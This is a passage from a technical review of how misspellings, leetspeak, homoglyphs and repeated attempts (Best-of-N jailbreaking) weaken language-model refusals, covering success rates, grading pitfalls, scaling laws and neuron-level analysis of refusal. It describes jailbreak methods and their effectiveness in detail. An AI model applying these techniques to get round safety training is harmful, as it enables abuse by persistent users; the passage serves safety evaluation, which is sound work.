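Leetspeak therefore got slightly less harmful information out of each model than plain spelling did. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that models have learned to treat disguised characters as a warning sign and refuse more firmly. But most of the differences are tiny. Out of a possible 243 points (81 answers, each graded up to 3), GPT-5's score fell by 2, Claude's by 5 and Gemini's by 16. Only Gemini's fall is large enough to need much explaining, and the paper gives no paired test of it. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju quote a reply in which Claude remarks on an attempt to get round its refusal, but it answered a request split into parts, not one in leetspeak.

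The results show that leetspeak was not a useful disguise in a single attempt, and that rewording the request had a larger effect. Replacing explicit terms with indirect ones raised the severity scores by 8 to 13 points, and presenting the request as having a legitimate purpose raised them to between 45% and 72%. Persuasion also had a far larger effect than misspelling in the 2024 results.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also repeated eight of the requests ten times each. With both clean spelling and leetspeak, the ten grades for a request never differed by more than one level. Chance therefore played little part in those answers, although eight requests are a small sample. If models treat leetspeak as suspicious, people who use it for fun may get more refusals, but the study included no harmless requests in leetspeak, so its data can't show whether they do.

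*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) reports much worse results for older and smaller open models. The study altered ten harmful requests in fifteen ways, with up to five variants of each, and made more than 2,800 attempts on seven models. Homoglyph versions succeeded 92% of the time on Mistral 7B, 42% on Phi-3 and 10% on gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Size did not predict the success rate. Among four DeepSeek-R1 models, the average success rate over all types of alteration was 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 78% for the 7-billion one and 64% for the 32-billion one.

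Sarabamoun reports no success rate for the ten requests in plain text, so we can't tell how much the strange characters contributed. The version of Mistral 7B that Xie and colleagues tested complied with 67% of unsafe requests that had not been altered. If Mistral 7B would also have answered most of these ten in plain text, homoglyphs added little to its 92%. Sarabamoun also gives no separate figure for leetspeak, because the study combines it with other encodings such as Base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

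The study's confidence intervals are also too narrow. They extend only 3 to 4 points either side of each model's average, which might be justified if the study had used hundreds of separate requests. But it used only ten, and variants of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Adding more variants of those ten can't show how a model would treat an eleventh. If a test is limited to 400 prompts, using 400 different requests with one noisy version each gives a much better estimate of the average effect than using ten requests with forty versions each.

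### Confused and vague answers

The result of a noise test also depends on how the grader treats confused answers. Xie and colleagues count them as refusals. In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues label each answer harmful, unclear, unrelated or a refusal, and count everything except refusals as a successful attack.

Both rules can badly mislead when a model doesn't understand the request. Under one rule the model counts as perfectly safe, and under the other it counts as completely unsafe. When Xie and colleagues encoded their requests in a simple substitution cipher, Mistral 7B's compliance rate fell from 67% to zero, but they found that most models failed to understand encoded requests and often produced nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues sent requests in Base64 to 14 models and report an average attack success rate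 of 46%, which includes unrelated replies from three models that couldn't decode the text (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

Typos can lower a model's refusal rate without making it give harmful help more often. Suppose a model gives harmful help for 20 of 400 clean requests and refuses the other 380. When the requests contain typos, it still gives harmful help 20 times, but it refuses only 350 requests and gives confused answers to the other 30.

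| How the tester counts confused answers | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| As refusals | 5% harmful compliance | 5% |
| As successful attacks | 5% harmful compliance | 12.5% |
| Separately | 5% harmful compliance, 0% confused | 5% harmful compliance, 7.5% confused |

Only the last row describes what happened. Counting confusion as refusal can also make noise look protective. If noise turned 10 of the 20 harmful answers into confused ones, harmful compliance would fall to 2.5%, even though the model had not become better at judging harm. This may partly explain Gemini's lower leetspeak score, since a reply that misunderstood the request would contain no harmful details and would probably get a grade of 0.

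Vague answers cause a similar problem. In one example from David and colleagues, Llama flatly refused a clean request about breaking into the Pentagon. When every second word had a typo, it again said it couldn't help, but then described in general terms the security measures such a building has. David and colleagues present this as a failure of the model's safety training. Another grader might call it a refusal with harmless background information. Whether the pair counts as a flip depends on whether that background would help someone commit the crime.

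Zbib and colleagues had people check 44 replies that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some harmful content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user to something safe. Just over half were clearly harmful, so the drop in refusals in their noise test overstates the rise in harmful help. The 44 replies come from an audit that covered several forms of Arabic, and noisy prompts alone may well produce a larger share of confused answers.

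Automatic judges disagree most about these borderline cases. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two language models grade the answers of 21 others. The two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge gave Llama 3.1 8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11%, and the other gave it 1.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas report that the judges mostly disagreed about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning before the help. A difference of about 1 percentage point between judges is as large as the net effect of typos in the experiment by David and colleagues, so a tester needs the same judge for the clean and noisy runs.

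Simple judges do worse. Xie and colleagues compared several judges' grades with human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Searching for stock refusal phrases scored 37, while a small language model trained on human labels scored 81. Sarabamoun graded largely by keywords and similar rules, with a manual check of ambiguous cases. Some language models also refuse to judge. Llama 3 8B scored below zero when told to reason step by step, because it often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to grade the answer.

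Even a good judge adds false flips. If a judge is right 95% of the time and errs independently on the clean and noisy answers, then in 400 pairs with no real change it would misjudge exactly one answer in about 38 pairs (400 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Each of those pairs would look like a flip, which is more than the 28 flips in the example at the start of this section. In practice the number is likely to be lower, because a judge will usually treat two nearly identical refusals the same way. If the mistakes are random, they fall about equally in both directions and mainly make real effects harder to detect. They matter more when noise makes them more frequent in one direction, for instance if a judge mistakes a muddled answer for compliance. In the Arabic study the judge was right about 90% of the answers to standard prompts and 87.5% of those to noisy ones, but the overall accuracy doesn't show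 which way it erred.

A practical remedy is to have people regrade both answers in every pair that flipped, without telling them which answer came from the noisy prompt. Potraghloo and colleagues did this for two of their models. For one, the rise in harmful compliance shrank from 18.4 points to 13.6. In the invented example, regrading the flips would mean reading 56 answers instead of 800. The graders should also read a random sample of the pairs that didn't flip, since an automatic judge can miss real changes as well as report false ones.

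## Measuring refusal when a request is sent many times

The attack success rate at N is the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer in N attempts. It measures the risk from a user who keeps trying. When N = 1, it is the ordinary harmful compliance rate, and it can rise but not fall as N increases.

### How small chances add up

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same chance p of getting harmful help, whatever happened in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

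1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400, even though the chance of success on each attempt stays at 1%.

A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that always refuses will appear to have complied with about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. With one attempt per request, the figure would be 1%. People therefore need to check the apparent successes before trusting a high rate after many attempts.

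The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that one of their own experiments violated this assumption. They sent the same prompt every time and ran the model at temperature 0, so a hundred attempts amounted to one attempt repeated. After they raised the temperature to 1, at least 97% of the answers to a typical request were different. They recommend counting the different answers to each request.

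### Easy and hard requests

Some requests are much harder to get past a model than others, and the average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 2% chance, for an average of 1.05%. The table compares the true success rate with the rate the formula predicts from this average.

| Attempts | Hard half | Easy half | True rate | Rate predicted from the average |
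|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 18.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 86.7% | 48% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

When some requests are more likely to succeed than others, a prediction based on their average chance of success per attempt overestimates the share that will succeed at least once over repeated attempts, because it assumes every request is moderately easy. After 100 attempts, most of the easy requests have already succeeded, so repeating them adds nothing to that share, and few of the hard ones have succeeded.

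Zhang and colleagues found that the gap can be large. They tested three open models from 2024 on 100 harmful requests, with 100 noisy versions of each request.

| Model | Average chance per attempt | Predicted rate at 100 attempts | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | almost 100% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | almost 100% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 99% | 62% |

On Gemma, 38 of the 100 requests never got a harmful answer, while the other 62 got one in about 7% of attempts on average. Reporting only the 4.3% average across all requests would understate the danger from a persistent user, but using it in the formula would overstate that danger.

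A tester who has stored the answers can calculate the rate without assuming anything about p. If k of the M stored answers to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes at least one harmful answer is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers from M. With 2 harmful answers among 100, a random ten include at least one with a probability of 19%, and a random fifty with a probability of 75%. The average of this figure over all requests is the attack success rate at N. It requires at least N stored answers per request, so a tester who stops at 100 needs some kind of model to say anything about 1,000.

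### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which tested 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, each in up to 10,000 noisy versions. A program shuffled letters inside words, randomly switched letters between capitals and lower case, and replaced a few characters. A harmless question might become "hOw dO I FnId a gOod DcOtor naER mE?". A person can still read this, but hardly anyone would type it by accident, so the results concern deliberate noise.

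GPT-4o graded each answer, and attempts at each request stopped after the first answer that counted as harmful. The researchers also read every answer that GPT-4o flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
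| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

All of these models are at least two years old. When each request was sent once in clean text, one of 159 (0.6%) succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both would have looked almost perfectly safe in a conventional safety test.

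The study's error bars show how much the success rates vary between simulated runs on the same 159 requests, but they leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. Including it makes the margin on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78% about 6 percentage points either way. Stopping at the first flagged answer can also make the rates too low. When a person later overruled GPT-4o's flag, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues attribute the levelling off of some models' success rates at large N to this.

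They also found that the same requests tend to be difficult for different models. When they ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. This is further evidence against using one average chance for every request.

### Noise or repetition?

The jump from 0.6% to 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could come from the noisy spelling, the 10,000 attempts, or both. Even a clean request gets different answers when the model chooses its words partly by chance. To separate the causes, Hughes and colleagues also sent each clean request 500 times at temperature 1, the temperature used in the main test.

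Their text gives noisy success rates at 500 attempts of 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it describes as 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the clean rates. However, the paper's own cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude. The text has apparently swapped the two models, and the factor of 22 probably belongs to Claude. On that reading, the clean rates follow by division:

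| Model | Noisy, 500 attempts | Ratio | Clean, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 3.5 | about 7% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 3.5 | about 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 22 | about 2.5% |

Repetition alone therefore got GPT-4o to give harmful answers to roughly a fifth of the requests, but got Claude to do so for very few. Noise made a large difference on all three models. A study that compares many noisy attempts with one clean attempt will attribute some of the effect of repetition to noise, and for GPT-4o this error would have been considerable.

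Hughes and colleagues think that noise works by making the model's answers more varied. This is clearly part of the explanation at temperature 0, where most models gave practically the same answer to a clean request every time. Sending the clean request 500 times at that temperature raised the attack's success rate by almost nothing, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro, while adding noise still worked. In the noisy test, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

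At temperature 1, variety alone can't explain why sending noisy versions of a request would beat repeating the clean one. If each noisy version gets one attempt, the chance that all N fail depends only on the request's average chance of success across the versions, not on how widely the versions differ. Noise must therefore raise that average for at least some requests to beat clean repetition.

### Why a successful prompt often fails the second time

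Hughes and colleagues resent each prompt that had drawn a harmful answer once another 100 times. Across text, images and audio, about 20% of the new answers were harmful. For text alone, 30% were harmful, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This is what one would expect when a search stops at its first success, because the winning prompt may simply have been lucky. Suppose that one noisy version in 100 has a 50% chance of working and the other 99 have a 0.5% chance. Versions of the first kind are rare but often succeed, and the others are common but seldom do. Each kind produces about half of the first successes. If someone sends the winning prompt again, it works about 25% of the time:

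½ × 50% + ½ × 0.5% ≈ 25%

The measured 30% is far above the 1% average for a new version, but still well short of reliable. Some of it must come from easy requests, for which almost any spelling works fairly often. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either every time or never, because the answers varied little between attempts.

A developer who finds a harmful exchange in the logs and retests the prompt once will therefore often see a refusal, but that doesn't show the problem is gone.

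### Twenty-five attempts

Vega, Huang and colleagues (*Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, 2024) tested how much a casual user could gain from far fewer attempts. They made 25 randomly altered copies of each of the 450 requests in the version of SORRY-Bench they used, and sent them to 17 models from 2024 or earlier. The models always output their most probable next token, so repeating a request unchanged would have produced the same answer. One answer to each unaltered request was therefore a fair baseline.

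On Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, which had safety training, the alterations raised the success rate by up to about 11 to 21 points. The gains were similar on Mistral, Zephyr and Vicuna, which lacked explicit safety training but still refused some requests. In Xie and colleagues' test on the same collection of requests, a single misspelled version raised compliance by only 3.4 points on average. The models and the noise differ between the two studies, but the arithmetic does predict a larger gain from many attempts than from one.

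Vega and colleagues also compared two kinds of alteration. Some inserted a random string at the start, at the end or somewhere inside the request. Others replaced, added or deleted single characters throughout the text. Both kinds gave the model 25 different prompts, but the character changes tended to be much more effective, so damage to the words themselves seems to matter, not just the number of versions. Larger models tended to be safer.

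To guard against judge errors, Vega and colleagues counted a request as a success only if the share of harmful answers exceeded a threshold, so these gains are not quite attack success rates at 25. They set the threshold separately for each kind of alteration, using 1,220 human-labelled examples. The threshold removes some false successes but can also miss a request that got one harmful answer. When they let the models choose words by random sampling, noise sometimes raised the success rate further.

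### Predicting the rate at larger N

Ten thousand attempts at every request cost a hundred times as much as a hundred, so a formula that predicts the larger test from the smaller one would be useful. Hughes and colleagues found that this one fitted most of their results well:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, expressed as a proportion, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A larger b means that ASR rises faster with extra attempts. If the law holds, every tenfold increase in N divides −log(ASR) by the same factor.

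GPT-4o's published attack success rate (ASR) rose from 49.4% at 100 attempts to 74.4% at 1,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.706 to 0.296, a factor of 2.39. Under the power law, it should fall by the same factor between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, to 0.124, which is a rate of 88.3%. The measured rate was 88.7%. This check slightly overstates the law's accuracy, because the published rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts are estimates that draw on the full run.

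Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 across text, images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates, partly because the method treated requests that had not yet succeeded as ones that never would.

That assumption can be badly wrong. A request with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace it with a smooth distribution of chances across requests, called a beta distribution, which leaves room for small chances above zero. When N is large, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks according to

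1 − ASR(N) ≈ [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

where n is the number of attempts already made and α describes how common very hard requests are. A small α means that there are many. If 30% of requests have survived 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 9.5% should survive 1,000. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is nearly the same law as the one Hughes and colleagues fitted. It also explains where the law comes from. A single request's chance of survival falls exponentially, but a mixture of easy and hard requests falls more slowly because the hard ones remain.

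Feng and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of attack, including character noise. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Predictions made directly from each request's observed success rate had an average error of 12.04 points and were mostly too low.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with N, the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, character noise succeeded less often on the first attempt than a method that adds computer-generated text to the request, but overtook it by the fifteenth. Someone comparing the two on a single attempt would have wrongly concluded that character noise was the lesser risk.

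### Is it really a power law?

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the curve looks like a power law only over a limited range. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's chance of success roughly follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than the beta distribution implies, so the exponent keeps growing with the number of attempts instead of staying constant. In one experiment, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts reduces the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2.

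Biroli fitted the competing statistical models to 100 noisy versions of each request, then predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 versions. On two Qwen language models, the new statistical model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

Researchers also disagree about how the success rate behaves at very large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that it normally grows slowly with the number of attempts, but grows exponentially when an attacker inserts crafted text into the prompt. Biroli suggests that reported changes to exponential behaviour may come from small test sets. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the curve depends only on that request, whose chance of being refused every time is (1 − p)^N. The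 two-group example above behaves this way once every request in the easy half has succeeded. Biroli's experiments used random noise, not inserted text, so they don't settle how crafted text affects the success rate.

The evidence against the power law also has limits. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model. It used character noise on only one model, as a check. The main judge was also very unreliable. In a human audit of one model's answers, only 14% of those it had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The new model still predicted better than its rivals with the stricter judge's labels.

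The disagreement matters little to a tester extrapolating over a modest range, since the simple law's predictions were within a few points when N grew tenfold. It matters more for claims about very large N. Hughes and colleagues suggest that any request might eventually succeed with enough attempts, but a fitted curve that approaches 100% can't establish that. Under Biroli's strictest labels, about a tenth of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts.

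### Newer models

There is less evidence for newer models. In a comment under the forum post *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers reported a success rate of 69.2% at 3,000 attempts against o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. The researcher credited o1-mini's training to write out intermediate steps before answering with making it somewhat more robust. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) added in the conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that the method also worked on reasoning models such as o1.

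GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, is the most recent commercial model for which these studies report an attack success rate with character noise. Feng and colleagues measured 93% at 1,000 attempts with one judge and 89% with another. The earlier study measured 85% for GPT-4o mini at 1,000 attempts. The two studies used different judges and checks, so the higher rates don't show that the newer model was less safe, but they give no sign that the problem had disappeared by then.

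*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers much newer models but a different kind of attack, in which a program rewrites the request step by step. With one such method, 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and later steps added fewer and fewer. Rewording changes a request much more than misspelling it does, so these figures can't replace a noise test. Only a repeated-attempt test would show whether a current model does far better than GPT-4.1 mini against scrambled spelling.

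### Limits on the number of attempts

The success rates at 10,000 attempts apply only if nobody stops the user. A company that runs a model on its own servers can lower the rate by limiting how many messages an account sends, but the same limit can help much more on one model than on another. At 50 attempts, the rate in the 2024 tests was 42% for GPT-4o, 34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Stopping at 50 attempts instead of 10,000 cut GPT-4o's rate by only about half, because so many requests succeeded early, but it cut Gemini's by more than four fifths.

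Account monitoring can be stricter because it compares messages. Someone with a harmless question may retype it two or three times, but is unlikely to send a hundred scrambled versions. Suppose that a service suspends an account after ten refusals of recognisably the same harmful request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the user has about a 10% chance of success before the suspension, compared with 63% over a hundred attempts. A user with ten accounts has a 63% chance again unless the service links the accounts. The monitoring system also has to recognise the noisy versions as one request, which depends on how well it reads misspelled text.

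These are calculations, and the studies above did not measure how often a real service would catch such a user in time. Neither kind of limit helps with open models, which people can run on their own computers as often as they like.

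## Finding out why a misspelling changes the answer

Success rates measure how often noisy text gets a model to give harmful help, but not why. The reason matters because each possible cause has a different remedy. If the model fails to recognise a misspelled word, correcting the spelling first should help. If its refusal training contained too few misspellings, developers can add more. If any small change to a message can change a borderline decision, correcting the spelling removes only one of many such changes.

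### Three explanations

The best-known explanation is "mismatched generalization", a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A model learns to read from an enormous amount of text, including typos, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to overfit, meaning it fits the patterns in its examples too closely. On this view, the model understands a misspelled harmful request, but its habit of refusing doesn't extend to misspelled text.

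Wei and colleagues also describe a conflict between the goals of being helpful and being safe. A persuasive argument exploits that conflict, whereas a typo gives the model no new reason to help. This may be why persuasion and misspelling had such different effects in the 2024 tests.

Another possibility is that the model relies on a few sensitive words to decide whether to refuse, and a misspelling stops it from recognising them. It could still get enough from the rest of the sentence to give a useful answer.

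The remaining explanation, random disturbance, does not depend on spelling as such. Suppose a model gives every request a score and refuses when the score is above zero. Harmful requests have an average score of 2 and harmless ones an average of −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model then refuses 97.7% of the harmful requests and 2.3% of the harmless ones. If noise adds a random amount to each score, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the model refuses 92.1% of the harmful requests and 7.9% of the harmless ones.

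Harmful compliance has more than tripled, even though the noise raises scores as often as it lowers them. Without noise, the model refuses most harmful requests, so more answers can flip to compliance than to refusal. A McNemar test that finds significantly more flips to compliance therefore doesn't rule out random disturbance.

### An experiment to separate them

To help tell the explanations apart, a tester could send each request in four forms: unchanged, with typos in the sensitive words, with the same number of typos in other words, and with a small correctly spelled change such as an added "please". The tester would then train two copies of the model on extra examples of good refusals and good answers, with typos in the examples for only one copy, and repeat the test on both.

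| Measurement | Thin training | Missed word | Random disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos outside the sensitive words | May matter | Little effect | Matter about as much |
| A small change without typos | Little effect | Little effect | Some effect |
| Refusals of harmless requests that contain sensitive words | No clear prediction | Fall | Rise |
| Extra training with typos | Helps more than clean training | Helps if the model learns to recognise the words | Helps no more than clean training |

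More than one explanation can be true. Limited training could even cause a model to miss a misspelled word, if the model learned to refuse only when it saw the word's usual token.

Some earlier test results bear on these predictions. In the Arabic study, all five models refused more harmless prompts when the text was noisy. That fits random disturbance and is hard to explain by missed words alone, since a model that misses alarming words should refuse less. However, Vega and colleagues found that changing characters worked better than inserting random strings. If any disturbance were enough, the two should have worked about equally well, unless the character changes disturbed the models more. The slightly lower severity scores for leetspeak in 2025 would make sense if those models' training had covered leetspeak.

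### Models can read badly corrupted text

Thin training can explain a changed answer only if the model still understands the noisy request. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested how well models understand noisy text by corrupting school maths problems and counting correct answers. Their study, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. In the harshest shuffling condition, they scrambled every word of three or more letters, which would turn the doctor question into something like "oHw do I dnif a dogo ortcdo enra me?"

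DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, scored 94.4% on the clean problems and 90.4% on the fully shuffled ones. Typos lowered its score more, to 74.8% when 30% of the eligible words had them and to 16.0% when all did. Shuffling keeps all the letters of a word, while typos remove or replace some. The typos were also far heavier than ordinary ones, because each chosen word received a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion.

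The problems were easier to reconstruct than many requests would be. Zhuo and colleagues left numerals unchanged, and the test set has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of the problems in training. The study also didn't measure refusals.

Unusual tokens alone had only a small effect. When Qwen3 30B received correctly spelled text with every character as a separate token, its score fell from 94.1% to 91.4%.

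In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how models manage this. They also split correctly spelled questions into characters, then checked at each layer whether the original words could be read from the model's activations. At the best layer, 51 to 97% of the words could be read, depending on the model and the test. The researchers then removed the part of the activations that corresponded to each word. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards but hardly at all when they started late, so the models evidently rely on the words they rebuild.

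The same method could help tell whether a model fails to refuse a misspelled request because it missed the sensitive word or because of thin training. If the word is absent from the model's activations, the model missed it. If the word is present, thin training is the more likely cause. The layer at which the model rebuilds the word also matters. On one test, Llama 3.2 3B eventually rebuilt more of the words than Qwen2.5 7B (70% against 54%), yet it lost 35.8 points of accuracy while Qwen lost only 2.3. Llama rebuilt most of its words in later layers, perhaps too late to use them. Yang and colleagues tested question answering, so their results don't show whether refusal depends on the same process.

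### When understanding outlasts refusal

A model has to understand a request to give substantive help with it. If u is the share of harmful requests that it understands and r is the share of those that it refuses, and it helps with the rest, then

harmful compliance rate = u × (1 − r)

Suppose that a model understands every clean request and refuses 95% of them, so its harmful compliance rate is 5%. With moderate noise, it understands 90% of requests and refuses 70% of those, so the rate rises to 27%. With extreme noise, it understands 10% and refuses 30% of those, so the rate is only 7%. This invented example illustrates why the most dangerous noise is the kind that leaves requests readable but makes the model less likely to refuse them.

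Zhuo and colleagues show that u can stay high on text so noisy that most people would struggle to read it. This makes thin training a possible explanation, but without a measurement of r, it doesn't show that refusal fails before understanding does.

### Looking inside the refusal decision

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) measured how misspelling a sensitive word affects a model at the moment it starts its answer. The main experiment used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and 16 harmful requests.

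1. They calculated a refusal score. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Refusals tend to start with words like "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". The score F is the average logit of a few refusal openings minus the average logit of a few compliant ones. A positive F predicts a refusal. In three families of models its sign matched the actual answer for 94 to 100% of harmful requests.
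2. They swapped neighbouring letters in the sensitive words, as in "doctro", and calculated F again. The difference is the effect of the misspelling on the model's inclination to refuse.
3. They looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is one of 350,208 small units in the model, each with an activation that depends on the text. For each neuron they multiplied the change in its activation by its fixed influence on F. The result is large only if the neuron reacts to the misspelling and also affects refusal. They selected the top 50, which were all in the last fifth of the model's layers.
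4. They ran the misspelled requests again, but set those 50 neurons to the values they had had on the clean requests.

Suppose that a misspelling lowers F from 10 to 6. If restoring the neurons brings F back to about 10, they account for the whole drop, but if F stays at 6, something else caused it. In the experiment, restoring them recovered 107.7% of the gap between refusal and compliance, slightly more than all of it.

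This is good evidence that the misspelling affects refusal through a small part of the model. It is weaker evidence of the effect's size, because the results table gives the share of the drop that was recovered but not how large the drop was. Fifty neurons could account for all of a drop that was too small to change any answer.

Another comparison supports the missed-word explanation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the sensitive words with blanks instead of misspelling them, the method picked out 32 of the same 50 neurons. This suggests that swapping two letters in a word affects this part of the model in much the same way as deleting the word. However, the method favours neurons with a strong fixed influence on F, so any change that makes the model less likely to refuse might select many of the same ones. The misspellings were also all in sensitive words, so the comparison can't show whether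 their position matters.

### What the fifty neurons control

Liu and colleagues also switched the 50 neurons off while Qwen3 4B answered 520 correctly spelled harmful requests. The form of the answer changed in 80% of cases, but only 3 of the 520 answers counted as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. This suggests that the model's defence doesn't depend on those neurons alone.

In 296 cases, the model replaced its usual "I'm unable to assist" with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. The neurons seem to control the standard wording of a refusal, while other parts of the model still keep it from helping. Another 96 answers were unclear, and some started as an article or a story before changing direction. Even if every unclear answer had been harmful, the harmful compliance rate would have been 19%, far below the 80% of answers that changed form.

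A misspelling can therefore lower F considerably while changing only the wording of the refusal. A judge that looks for stock refusal phrases could mistake the new wording for compliance. This may have happened in a separate test in the paper, which used the 16 original requests and cut answers off after 60 tokens. In that test, switching off the 50 neurons appeared to turn 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That is hard to reconcile with 3 in 520, and the difference is probably because this test used a looser standard for compliance.

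The result also depends on the model. Switching off 50 neurons lowered F by about 60% in Qwen3 4B and 39% in Llama 3.2 3B, but had no effect in Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. *Perturbation Probing* supports the missed-word explanation for the opening of a refusal in one small model. It doesn't explain why a misspelling would lead a model to actually give harmful help.

### An effect without a misspelling

Some changes to the input can weaken refusals without misspelling any word. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (AAAI 2025) added one character, usually a space, to the end of the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message. The message itself didn't change. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

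On 100 harmful requests, the extra space raised the harmful compliance rate of Vicuna 7B from 3% to 100% and that of Mistral 7B from 21% to 58%. Llama 3 8B's rate rose only from 0% to 3%, and Llama 2's stayed at 0%. The grading relied on refusal phrases and agreed with a manual check in 74 of 80 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a jump from 3% to 100% is too large to be a grading error.

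Lin and colleagues traced the effect to the text models are trained on. Tokenizers usually join a space to the word that follows it, so a space rarely appears as a token of its own. When it does, a number tends to come next, at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers they examined. With the extra space, 82% of Vicuna's answers began with a number, compared with none before. The researchers think the model had started a numbered list and so went on to fill it in.

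No sensitive word was misspelled, so the missed-word explanation can't apply. Random disturbance fits badly because the space pushed the answers in one direction. Thin training fits best. The researchers trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 general instructions, adding the extra space for only one copy. When tested with the space, that copy had a harmful compliance rate of 23%, compared with 99% for the other. It was still vulnerable to other characters, which suggests that it had learned to handle the extra space but not oddities in general.

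A noise test can pick up effects like this by accident if the program that adds typos also changes spaces, line breaks or the template.

### Why greater ability cuts both ways

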